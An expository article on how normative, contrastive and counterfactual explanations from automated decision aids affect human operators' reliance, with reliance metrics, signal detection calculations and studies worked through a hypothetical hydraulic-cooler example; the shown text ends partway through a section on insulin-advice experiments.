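# Combining normative, contrastive and counterfactual explanations for operators of automated decision aids

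## Operators, decision aids and how their joint performance is measured

An automated decision aid gives a person an estimate or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Doctors use such aids to read scans, and maintenance staff use them to judge whether a pump or a valve is wearing out. The operator is the person who monitors the equipment and decides whether to act on the advice. Because the advice is sometimes wrong, a good operator has to do more than follow it. Designers have tried to help by adding explanations, which can be normative (showing what is typical of the reported state), contrastive (showing why the aid gave this answer and not another) or counterfactual (showing a change to the input that would have changed the answer). Experiments on how explanations affect operators have produced conflicting results, possibly in part because researchers have measured different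 things under the same names.

### From sensor readings to advice

Under condition-based maintenance, a plant services a component when measurements show that it has deteriorated, rather than at fixed intervals. Researchers often test this approach on hydraulic machinery. *A Hydraulic Actuator Condition Monitoring Dataset for Machine Learning* (Adams, Steele et al., 2026) presents data from six industrial actuators (devices that turn fluid pressure into movement) under various faults and loads, for use in models that estimate an actuator's health in real time. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive, holds a dataset for a whole hydraulic system that labels the cooler in each operating cycle as at full efficiency, at reduced efficiency or close to total failure.

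Labels like these make it possible to build an aid. Sensors record quantities such as pressure, temperature and flow, and software condenses the recordings into features, which are single numbers such as the mean temperature over a cycle. A classifier uses these features to choose one state from a fixed list. Training adjusts the classifier so that its answers match the labels on past cases as closely as possible. *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe, 2021) describes an aid of this type. Its original classifier was a random forest that used 68 features from 17 sensors. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, each of which is a chain of comparisons with thresholds. For a valve, pump or cooler, the operator sees one of three states (normal functioning, minor malfunctioning or failure) beside a table of probabilities.

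Suppose a hypothetical cooler has an aid that uses only two features, temperature and flow. The readings are 55 °C and 9.5 litres a minute, and the aid reports "reduced performance" rather than "normal". Each possible pair of readings is a point on a plot of temperature against flow, and the classifier divides this plot into regions. The line between "normal" and "reduced performance" is the decision boundary, the set of input values at which the answer switches. With 68 features, the boundary lies in a 68-dimensional space, so nobody can see it.

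A local explanation covers one answer, such as why the classifier labelled 55 °C and 9.5 litres a minute "reduced performance". A global explanation describes the classifier's overall logic, for instance that temperature generally counts for more than flow. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues chose local explanations for their experiment because they expected these to help people judge whether a particular answer was right, which is what the cooler's operator has to do.

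The operator now either accepts the advice and schedules an inspection, or overrides it and keeps the machine running. If a drifting sensor has misled the aid and the cooler is fine, accepting the advice causes a needless stop. Following wrong advice in this way is called overreliance. If the cooler really has lost performance, overriding the advice is underreliance, and the machine runs hot until somebody notices. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. The University of Toronto's *Human-AI Interaction* project page argues for explanations on the practical grounds that people who cannot reason about their tools tend to decide badly how far to rely on them, which matters most in places like nuclear power plants. The page also calls understanding a prerequisite for trust, but trusting an aid is different from relying on it appropriately.

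### Trust, reliance, and what questionnaires can show

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022; XAI is short for explainable AI) follows the engineers John Lee and Katrina See in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, what the person then does with the advice. Either can occur without the other. An operator may distrust the cooler's aid but follow it because there is no time to check, or trust it in general but override it today because a colleague has just reported a faulty temperature sensor.

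Researchers have not always distinguished trust from reliance. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments. Lai and Tan reported that explanations increased trust, which they measured as the percentage of cases in which people went along with the machine. Cheng and colleagues, who measured trust with a survey, reported that explanations left it unchanged. These findings need not conflict, because the experiments measured different things. Scharowski and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

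A trust score is worth having, but it is a poor substitute for a record of what operators did. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people used a simulated aid to judge whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The correlation between their trust scores and how often they agreed with the aid was r = .25. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a higher correlation, r = .425, between a questionnaire on willingness to rely on an AI system and the tendency to follow its recommendations. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures share about 6% of their variation in the first study and 18% in the second.

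Researchers usually measure trust in automation with a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate their agreement, from one to seven, with twelve statements, such as that the system is reliable or that they are suspicious of it. Five of the statements express distrust, so researchers normally reverse those scores before averaging. The standard measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which respondents rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also compare these factors in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. These fifteen choices determine the weights in the total score. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues gave modified versions of both questionnaires after each block of twelve decisions, so the scores describe a whole block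 and cannot show which piece of advice the operator doubted.

Accuracy, decision time and workload are also separate measures. An operator who accepts everything from an aid that is right 95% of the time will be right 95% of the time without exercising any judgement. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) had participants assign uninhabited vehicles to missions with the help of an imperfect aid. They recorded accuracy, decision time, workload and how often participants verified the advice. They point out that people can deliberately check less to keep their workload down. So if workload falls when the cooler's aid gains an explanation, the explanation may have made checking easier, or the operator may have stopped checking.

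### Comparing decisions before and after advice

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the operator's final decision matches the advice. But an operator who agrees that the cooler is degraded might have reached the same decision without the aid, so the rate doesn't measure the aid's influence. Many experimenters therefore ask for a decision before showing the advice and again afterwards. If the answer is a quantity, they can then compute the weight of advice, which is the change in the operator's estimate divided by the difference between the advice and the first estimate. An operator who first puts the cooler's efficiency at 80%, sees an estimate of 60% and settles on 70% has a weight of advice of 0.5.

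Where the answer is a state, as with the cooler, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose a pair of rates, both of which leave out every case in which the person and the aid agreed from the start:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases in which the person was first wrong and the advice was correct, the share in which the person switched to the correct answer.
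- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases in which the person was first correct and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person stayed with the correct answer.

An older method of counting uses only the advice and the final decision. The table shows both methods, following the comparison in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments.

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Older count | Count by Schemmer and colleagues |
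|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | Appropriate reliance | Correct reliance on the aid |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | Underreliance | Underreliance |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Appropriate reliance | Left out |
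| Correct | Correct | Correct | Appropriate reliance | Left out |
| Correct | Correct | Wrong | Underreliance | Left out |

The choice matters most in the fifth row. Under the older view, an operator who wrongly thought the cooler was degraded, and whose aid then wrongly confirmed it, counts as overreliant, though the advice changed nothing. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 report overreliance and 10 report RAIR, so two papers can differ in their rate of "inappropriate" reliance only because they count it differently.

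Asking participants for a decision before they see the advice may alter the behaviour under study, so results from this procedure are not interchangeable with results from studies that show the advice immediately. Spillner and colleagues found that participants who gave a first decision accepted wrong advice significantly more often than those who saw the advice immediately, whereas earlier work had suggested that people who commit themselves first are less easily misled.

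### Wrong advice as a signal

An operator can improve their overreliance rate just by rejecting more advice, and their underreliance rate just by accepting more. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, addresses this problem by separating the ability to tell two things apart from the general readiness to give one answer. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who must spot a system's inaccurate or unfair outputs.

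Wrong advice is treated here as the signal. Rejecting wrong advice is a hit, and accepting it is a miss. Rejecting correct advice is a false alarm, and accepting it is a "correct rejection", a confusing name here because the operator is rejecting the idea that the advice is wrong. The hit rate H is the proportion of wrong advice that the operator rejects, and the false-alarm rate F is the proportion of correct advice that the operator rejects. In the older sense of the terms, a miss is overreliance and a false alarm is underreliance.

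The theory supposes that each piece of advice leaves the operator with some impression of how suspect it is. Impressions vary, and those from wrong and from correct advice overlap, but wrong advice looks more suspect on average. The operator rejects whatever looks more suspect than some cutoff. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, two numbers describe the operator:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

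c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the operator rejects wrong and correct advice equally often. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the averages. The operator leans towards accepting advice when c is positive and towards rejecting it when c is negative.

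Suppose operators of the cooler receive 600 pieces of advice, 100 of them wrong, first with a plain display and then with two explanations, A and B. The figures are invented.

| Display | H | F | d′ | c | Appropriate responses out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.60 | 0.20 | about 1.10 | 0.29 | 460 |
| Explanation A | 0.60 | 0.10 | about 1.53 | 0.51 | 510 |
| Explanation B | 0.43 | 0.10 | about 1.10 | 0.73 | 493 |

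For the plain display, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is about 1.10. Both explanations reduce false alarms from 100 to 50. With explanation A, operators still catch 60 of the 100 pieces of wrong advice, so their discrimination has improved. With explanation B they catch only 43, and d′ is about 1.10 again. They have become more willing to accept advice, but no better at telling wrong advice from correct advice. The number of appropriate responses still rises by 33, because most of the advice was correct. Operators who accepted all the advice would give even more appropriate responses, 500 in total.

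*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports real data with a pattern that resembles explanation B. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and by 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and there was no sign that the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice depended on whether the advice was correct.

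The best cutoff depends on how often the aid is wrong and how serious each error is, so a lean towards acceptance is not in itself a fault. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula for this cutoff. For the cooler, five pieces of advice in six are correct. If both errors are equally serious, the formula implies that an operator should reject advice only when the impression is at least five times as likely to come from wrong advice as from correct advice. With a d′ of 1.10, that puts c at about 1.46, and the operator would catch only 18% of the wrong advice. If a missed error is five times as serious as a needless rejection, the best c falls to 0. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats overreliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and warns that scoring only hits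 favours suspicious operators.

The same calculation can change how published results are interpreted. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and those who saw advice without explanations had an RSR of 71.87% and an RAIR of 29.59%. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But an RAIR of about 30% means that the same people also rejected about 70% of the correct advice when they had initially disagreed with it. They mostly kept their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong, and with H at 0.72 and F at 0.70, d′ is about 0.04. In the group that saw highlighted words as explanations, d′ is about 0.23, which is better but still very low. These values are rough because they come from group averages and cover only cases of initial disagreement.

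Estimates for single operators are even rougher, because wrong advice is scarce. In the experiment by Rajabiyazdi and colleagues, each block of twelve decisions contained two wrong pieces of advice, so one person's hit rate in a block could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and z is infinite at 0 and 1. A common correction, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses in a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials. Two hits out of two then become 0.83 instead of 1. Even so, the step from one hit to two moves d′ by almost a whole unit, more than twice the gap between the plain display and explanation A. Some researchers prefer A′, which does not use the bell curves, but it does not solve the shortage of trials. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information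 Quality* (2025) describes a version of A′ that runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination.

Comparing these figures across papers requires checking what each paper calls the signal. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. It counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Where person and machine disagreed, people adopted 34% of the correct advice and 20% of the wrong advice. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.43 and a criterion (c) of about 0.63, where the positive c means a tendency to reject advice. If wrong advice is the signal instead, and rejecting it is a hit, the hit rate (H) becomes 0.80 and the false-alarm rate (F) becomes 0.66. Since z(1 − p) equals −z(p), d′ stays at 0.43 while c becomes −0.63. Claims about "more" or "fewer" false alarms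 also reverse when the convention changes.

Douer and Meyer use a third convention, in which the signal is the fault in the equipment. A hit means finding a defective item, whatever the aid reported, and sensitivity (d′) measures how well a person, an aid, or the two together distinguish defective items from sound ones. They also use "reliance" more narrowly, for the operator's response when an alarm stays silent, and "compliance" for the response when it sounds. In their first experiment, 60 students sorted simulated factory products by length, with a red or green light as advice. Students whose task allowed a sensitivity of 1.0 unaided reached a joint sensitivity of 2.0 with an aid whose own sensitivity was 2.3. This was much better than they could do alone, but they would have done better still by ignoring the product and following the light.

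## Normative explanations: showing what is typical

A normative explanation shows what is typical of the state the aid reports. If the aid labels the hypothetical cooler "reduced performance", the display might add that coolers with this label usually run at 52 to 58 °C and that this one is at 55 °C. It might instead show the records of a few past coolers with the same label. Either way, the operator can judge how well the label fits the machine. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) uses a narrower definition, in which a normative explanation is a set of training examples from the predicted class. The wider definition suits maintenance better because sensor readings are numbers and a range can summarise them.

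### Typical and required

"Normative" can also describe what a rule or standard requires, and an operating limit can be normative in either sense. Suppose a panel shows 60 °C as the upper limit for a healthy cooler. An engineer may have chosen this figure because 95% of past healthy cycles stayed below it, in which case a reading of 61 °C is only unusual. Or the manufacturer may have set it because the oil breaks down faster above 60 °C. A cooler at 61 °C then breaches a requirement, even if every cooler in the plant runs at that temperature. Operators need to know where a limit came from, because exceeding a statistical limit calls for a second look, while exceeding a required limit calls for action.

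### Examples, prototypes and ranges

Software can search the training data for the cases most like the present one, its nearest neighbours. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, did this for loan applications with the standardised Euclidean distance:

d = √ Σ [(xᵢ − yᵢ) / sᵢ]²

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the values of feature i in the two cases, and sᵢ is the feature's standard deviation, a measure of its usual spread. Dividing by sᵢ makes features with different units comparable. Suppose the standard deviations are 2 °C for temperature and 0.4 litres a minute for flow. The present cooler is at 55 °C and 9.5 litres a minute, past cooler A was at 56 °C and 9.0 litres a minute, and past cooler B was at 57 °C and 9.4 litres a minute. A is nearer to the present cooler on the raw numbers (1.1 against 2.0), but B is nearer after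 the division (1.0 against 1.3), because a difference of 0.5 litres a minute is larger relative to the usual spread than a difference of 2 °C.

Nearest neighbours can belong to any class, so a purely normative display has to filter them. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) describes a classifier that found the 20 most similar training images and a display that showed up to five of them, all from the predicted class. Users therefore saw five matching images whether 11 or all 20 neighbours belonged to the predicted class, and only the confidence score differed.

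A prototype is a single case that represents the whole class, such as the member with the smallest average distance to the others. It is quick to read but works badly when the class is varied. For example, a "reduced performance" class might include both clogged fins, which leave the oil hot and the flow normal, and a partly blocked line, which lowers the flow. One prototype can represent only one of these faults, and an average of the two would match no machine that anyone has observed. Suresh and colleagues make the same point about normative explanations in general, citing research on diagnosis from radiological images.

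A usual range summarises the class further. The software takes all training cycles labelled "reduced performance", sorts their temperatures and drops the extremes, which leaves 52 to 58 °C. The operator can check a reading against this range in a second, but it doesn't show the other states or how features are related.

### Where typicality misleads

The range describes how coolers with reduced performance behave, but the operator needs to know how probable reduced performance is at 55 °C. Suppose that normal cycles are nine times as common as reduced-performance cycles, and that 90% of reduced-performance cycles and 30% of normal cycles fall between 52 and 58 °C. Out of 1,000 cycles, the range then contains 90 with reduced performance and 270 normal ones. Judged by temperature alone, the chance of reduced performance is 25%, even though the reading is in the middle of the usual range for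 reduced performance.

Showing neighbours from every class makes this kind of overlap visible, but it also adds the comparison with alternatives that defines a contrastive explanation. Suresh and colleagues tried it with 14 physicians and a classifier that sorted electrocardiogram heartbeats into four types. When the neighbours disagreed, the physicians could consider whether the heartbeat was inherently ambiguous or the classifier had failed to learn the difference. With only a display of important features, they often abandoned their first assessment and searched the trace for something to justify a wrong answer.

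Rare but healthy states cause a different problem. A cooler at full load on the hottest day of the year may reach 57 °C with nothing wrong. If the training records come mostly from milder weather, they contain few normal cycles like this one, and the classifier may report reduced performance. The explanation draws on the same records, so it will support the classifier's result, but an operator who treats it as independent evidence will be overconfident in that result.

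A fault that is missing from the training data is an even bigger problem. A classifier with three labels must choose one of them, even if the real fault is air in the oil, which appears in no past record. Nearest neighbours always exist, however distant, so the display could show three examples of "reduced performance" without indicating that they are all far from the new case. Designers could make this visible by printing each neighbour's distance beside the usual distance within the class. A display of typical ranges warns the operator only if the new fault pushes some feature outside its range.

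Ranges also fail when features are typical one at a time but abnormal together. Suppose that coolers with reduced performance run at 52 to 58 °C and 8.9 to 10.1 litres a minute, and that the hotter ones almost always have the lower flow, with a correlation of r = −0.9. A reading of 58 °C and 10.1 litres lies within both ranges, yet hardly any past cooler combined the two. The Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlation into account, exposes this:

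D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Here a and b are the distances of the two readings from their averages, in standard deviations. With the same standard deviations as before, both ends of each range lie 1.5 standard deviations from the average. At 58 °C and 8.9 litres, D is about 1.5, which is unremarkable. At 58 °C and 10.1 litres, it is about 6.7, which is extreme. Whole examples work better than ranges in this case because each one shows temperature and flow together, so the operator can see that none matches the current readings.

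### What examples did for users

Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) introduced the term "normative explanation" to this literature in *The effects of example-based explanations in a machine learning interface*. They gave 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online platform where people draw an object and a recogniser tries to name it, either normative examples or comparative ones, which come from other classes. When the recogniser failed, people who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and rated its capability higher. Comparative examples did not always improve these perceptions. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the recogniser's limitations and surprised people.

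These results are perceptions and don't show whether anyone became better at spotting errors. Ratings of the recogniser's capability rose just after it had failed, which would be worrying in a plant, even if it may be welcome in a drawing game.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) measured the decisions of 26 participants, most of whom knew machine learning well. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant decided 16 cases alone, then decided the same 16 again with a classifier's answer, which was right in ten of them. Eight cases came with feature-based explanations, which show how much each feature or word contributed to the answer. The other eight came with the two nearest neighbours from the training data, each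 labelled with the classifier's answer and the true one. Participants thought aloud while deciding with the classifier's answers.

| Task | Alone | With feature-based explanations | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Participants were more accurate with examples than alone, and more accurate than the classifier, at 62.5%. They were not simply copying the neighbours' true answers, which would have given 63% on income and 60% on profession. When the classifier was wrong, feature-based explanations lowered participants' accuracy compared with working alone, while examples left it about the same.

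Chen and colleagues use participants' comments to explain the advantage. Many people form a view of the case before they look at the advice. Examples let them do this, but highlighted words distracted them, and one participant complained that the highlights made them "think less". People also learned new cues from the examples. One participant noticed that a biography and its neighbour mentioned the same organisation, and changed their answer from psychologist to teacher. With numerical weights, some people rejected correct advice because a weight looked slightly wrong. When the classifier had misjudged both neighbours, participants took this as a warning about the present case.

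Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. Of the eleven who preferred feature-based explanations, seven had done better with examples. The whole result needs caution because the sample was small, the gain from examples was statistically significant for profession (p = 0.04) but only marginal for income (p = 0.07), and thinking aloud probably made people engage more than they otherwise would.

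Larger experiments have not reproduced the gain. Cau and Spano divided 288 people among six conditions, and each person decided eight loan applications with advice that was right for five. One group saw the three nearest neighbours and the classifier's answer for each, but not the true outcomes. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. Eleven participants said the examples were easy to understand or made applications quick to compare, and another eleven said they lacked detail and were hard to trust fully. Before the experiment, Cau and Spano had worried that people would adopt the majority answer among the neighbours instead of studying each one.

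In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) had 274 people identify birds in 12 photographs before and after seeing a classifier's advice, which was right on seven. Explanations by example showed the two nearest training images, without labels. Accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points after advice with examples and by 7.2 after advice without any explanation. Participants also predicted which species the classifier would name. When it was wrong, people with good examples were 33.6 percentage points more accurate at predicting its answer than people with good feature-based explanations. So examples can help users predict a classifier's answers without making their own decisions more accurate.

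Prototypes have had a similarly weak effect on professionals. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the length of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Their model compares parts of each image with parts of images from its training data. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when the clinicians saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the matching images, though this further drop was not significant. Confidence rose slightly, but trust, reliance and decision time did not change significantly. The effect of explanations varied widely between clinicians. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. With only ten clinicians, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

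This format is also being tested on AI models in place of people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes prompts that tell a model to act as a study participant and then show it two labelled nearest neighbours, much as Chen and colleagues did with humans.

### Do examples of the reported state invite confirmation?

A classifier usually makes a mistake because the case resembles the wrong class. If the display shows only members of that class, they will resemble the case too. The operator therefore sees much the same evidence whether the advice is right or wrong, and the examples give reason to doubt it only when they resemble the case poorly.

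Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, tested this with photographs of birds. They cite an earlier experiment in which users who saw examples only from the predicted species accepted 81.5% of the wrong answers. In their own study, 60 people accepted or rejected the classifier's answer with the help of five example pictures. When all five came from the predicted species, 54.55% of decisions were correct, little better than the 50% expected by chance. When one picture came from each of the five most probable species, 64.58% were correct. Because the number of pictures was the same, the gain came from seeing the alternatives.

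Related experiments suggest that examples can shift people's judgement of the case itself. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) describes a study by Kenny, Quinn and Keane in which people rated a classifier's wrong answers as significantly more correct when they were shown with similar past cases, while ratings of right answers did not change. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues found that nearest neighbours helped people predict how a classifier would label an image, but also saw signs that the neighbours influenced how people classified the image themselves.

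The bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues fits this pattern. The rate of switching to correct advice (RAIR) was 41.1% without an explanation and 49.0% with examples, while the rate of resisting wrong advice (RSR) was 88.8% and 79.3%, respectively. Treating wrong advice as the signal, d′ falls from about 0.99 to 0.79 and c moves from −0.72 to −0.42. People with examples accepted more advice of both kinds and were no better at telling correct advice from wrong. These values are rough, like the earlier estimates from group averages. The drop in resistance to wrong advice was statistically significant only after Casolin and colleagues pooled this group with another that saw both examples and highlighted features.

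To understand why examples helped the participants in Chen and colleagues' study, we can look at the published counts for the 78 decisions in which people saw examples and the classifier was wrong.

| Classifier's answers on the two examples | Decisions | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 (87%) |
| One wrong | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| Both right | 33 | 9 (27%) |

Nearly all the protection came from cases where the display showed two earlier mistakes by the classifier. When it showed none, people reached the correct answer only about a quarter of the time. The classifier never got both examples wrong when its advice on the present case was right, so two mistakes were a reliable warning. The classifier's record on similar cases seems to have helped people more than the similarity itself, although the counts are small and combine two tasks. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest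 that examples brought no advantage in an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin because it used only examples that the classifier got right.

A plant's display could list, beside each similar past cycle of the cooler, what the aid reported and what the inspector found on opening the machine. The plant would have to inspect coolers that the aid classified as normal as well as those it flagged, because otherwise the faults the aid missed would never appear among the examples.

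## Contrastive explanations: why this answer and not another

An operator who sees only typical cases of "reduced performance" cannot tell whether "normal" would fit the machine just as well. A contrastive explanation compares the two. For the hypothetical cooler at 55 °C, the display might show that coolers with reduced performance usually run at 52 to 58 °C and normal ones at 40 to 46 °C. The reading is within the first range and 9 °C above the second.

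### Fact and foil

In the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms, the aid's answer is the fact and the alternative is the foil. Lipton points out in *Making a Difference* that a cause can explain an event relative to one foil but not another. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year, but it cannot explain why India had a famine when another country with the same drought did not. A lack of food reserves might explain that difference.

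According to Lipton, a contrastive explanation must cite a difference between the fact and the foil. This is usually something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Suppose Smith has paresis, a disease that syphilis can cause, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis only if Jones never had syphilis. Lipton rejects a simpler account, in which it is enough to explain the fact and note that it ruled out the foil. On that account, whatever explains why a runner beat one rival would explain why he beat all of them. But if he took steroids, that would explain why he beat a rival who took none, but not why he beat one who also took them.

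A display that lists everything in favour of "reduced performance" makes the same mistake. Suppose the cooler's classifier adds up a contribution from each feature for each state, and reports the state with the highest total. These figures are invented:

| State | Temperature | Flow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Reduced performance | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Close to failure | 2.3 | −0.5 | 1.8 |

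Flow adds 1.0 to the totals for both "reduced performance" and "normal", so it doesn't explain why the aid chose one over the other, although it would appear in a list of features supporting "reduced performance". Only temperature, with a difference of 2.0, explains that choice. If the foil is "close to failure", the difference is 1.5 for flow and 0.2 for temperature, so flow is the main part of the explanation.

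Lipton leaves open what an explanation should include when there are several differences, particularly if some favour the foil. This problem will arise constantly with an aid that has 68 features. If the display shows only the largest difference in favour of the aid's answer, the operator may never see several smaller ones that favour the foil.

Lipton was also writing about the causes of events, whereas an aid's explanation is about the aid. The reading of 55 °C caused the classifier to report reduced performance, but the cooler's deterioration probably made the oil hot, rather than the reverse. An operator who wants to know what is wrong with the cooler needs to find out about clogged fins, which a comparison of temperature ranges won't reveal.

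Contrastive explanations are easy to confuse with counterfactual ones, such as "the aid would have reported 'normal' at 48 °C". In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, Miller says that the foil in a contrastive explanation is a different outcome, while a counterfactual supposes a different cause. From the cooler's two usual ranges, the operator can tell only that the answer switches somewhere between 46 and 52 °C. The 48 °C figure narrows this down but does not show what is usual for either state.

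### From how people ask to how they decide

Miller argues that people's why-questions are contrastive even when they don't mention a foil. His example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" If the questioner expected her to leave it closed, "because she was hot" is a good answer. It is a bad answer if the questioner expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason for doing either. Listeners usually work out the intended foil from the situation or tone of voice.

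Some philosophers doubt that all explanations are contrastive. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that some why-questions have no foil, because a curious person may simply want the whole chain of events. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) mentions a different objection by Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks traditional theories could deal with contrasts anyway. The dispute matters less for operators than for philosophers, because Van Bouwel and Weber agree that people typically ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens. An operator who asks why the aid reported "reduced performance" was probably expecting "normal".

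The case for contrastive explanations in decision aids needs more than a claim about questions. It has five premises:

1. An operator who asks for an explanation has a particular alternative in mind.
2. The difference between the aid's answer and that alternative is easier to take in than a complete explanation.
3. The display can identify the right alternative.
4. An operator who takes in the difference understands the aid better.
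5. An operator who understands the aid better makes better decisions.

The first premise holds mainly for operators who are surprised by the aid's answer. An operator who wrongly believes that the cooler is degraded has no reason to ask anything if the aid gives the same wrong diagnosis.

The second premise has some support. *Explainable AI* (2017) repeats Lipton's point that a contrastive question is often easier to answer, because one needs to know only how the two cases differ. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) measured how much shorter contrastive explanations are for software agents that act on stored beliefs, desires and intentions. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six items, one of which is that a colleague with a coffee machine is out of her office. The explanation of why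 the agent fetched its own card rather than a colleague's has two items. Winikoff also generated 1,000 random plans and found that the median length of contrastive explanations stayed roughly the same once the full explanations had more than ten items.

A shorter explanation can take more effort to use. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, had people predict an agent's next move in a maze using a decision tree. The complete tree gave every move. The contrastive tree gave a move only where the agent departed from a simple strategy that participants had memorised, and otherwise referred them back to that strategy. When the complete tree was the same size or smaller, people did better with it on at least one measure. When the contrastive tree was much smaller, there was no significant difference. These trees described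 an agent's whole strategy instead of a single answer, and 36 of the 87 recruits were excluded from the analysis for failing the practice questions. Still, the experiment suggests that having to recall the contrast makes an explanation harder to use. A display that prints both temperature ranges side by side would avoid most of this difficulty.

The last premise is the weakest, because a contrastive explanation gives the aid's reasons for preferring its answer to the foil whether or not that answer is right. Suppose the cooler's oil is at 44 °C but a drifting sensor reads 55 °C. Comparing that reading with the range of 40 to 46 °C correctly explains why the aid reported "reduced performance", but it could also persuade an operator to stop a healthy machine.

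The two ranges also leave out how common each state is. In the earlier example, most cycles between 52 and 58 °C were normal because normal cycles were much more common overall. A display that shows 40 to 46 °C as the usual range for "normal" would make 55 °C look like decisive evidence against "normal" when it isn't.

The contrast could still help an operator who can check the readings independently. It identifies temperature as the reading that the choice between "normal" and "reduced performance" depends on, so the operator knows to check the oil with a second thermometer and can ignore the flow meter. Experiments are needed to find out whether people use contrasts in this way.

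### Two experiments on insulin advice

In *Evaluating XAI*, Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested understanding and decisions separately, in two experiments with 45 people each. Participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. Each situation listed three factors, such as the temperature, hours of sleep and planned exercise, and a fictitious aid gave advice.

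Both experiments compared three groups. The first saw the advice without an explanation. The second saw a rule-based contrast, which gave the conditions for the advised dose and for the alternative. For example, it might state that the temperature was below one threshold and that the advice would have been different above another. The third saw an example-based contrast, which described two past situations, one similar to the present in which the same advice had proved correct, and one in which the alternative had proved correct.

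In the first experiment, the aid was always right. After 18 practice cases, participants read 30 new situations, predicted what the aid would advise and named the factor that would decide its advice. People who had seen rules named the decisive factor more often than people who had seen examples or no explanation (p < .001). Examples were no better than no explanation (p = .796). Even without explanations, people named the right factor in nearly 70% of cases, compared with 33% expected from guessing, so the task may have been too easy to show larger differences.

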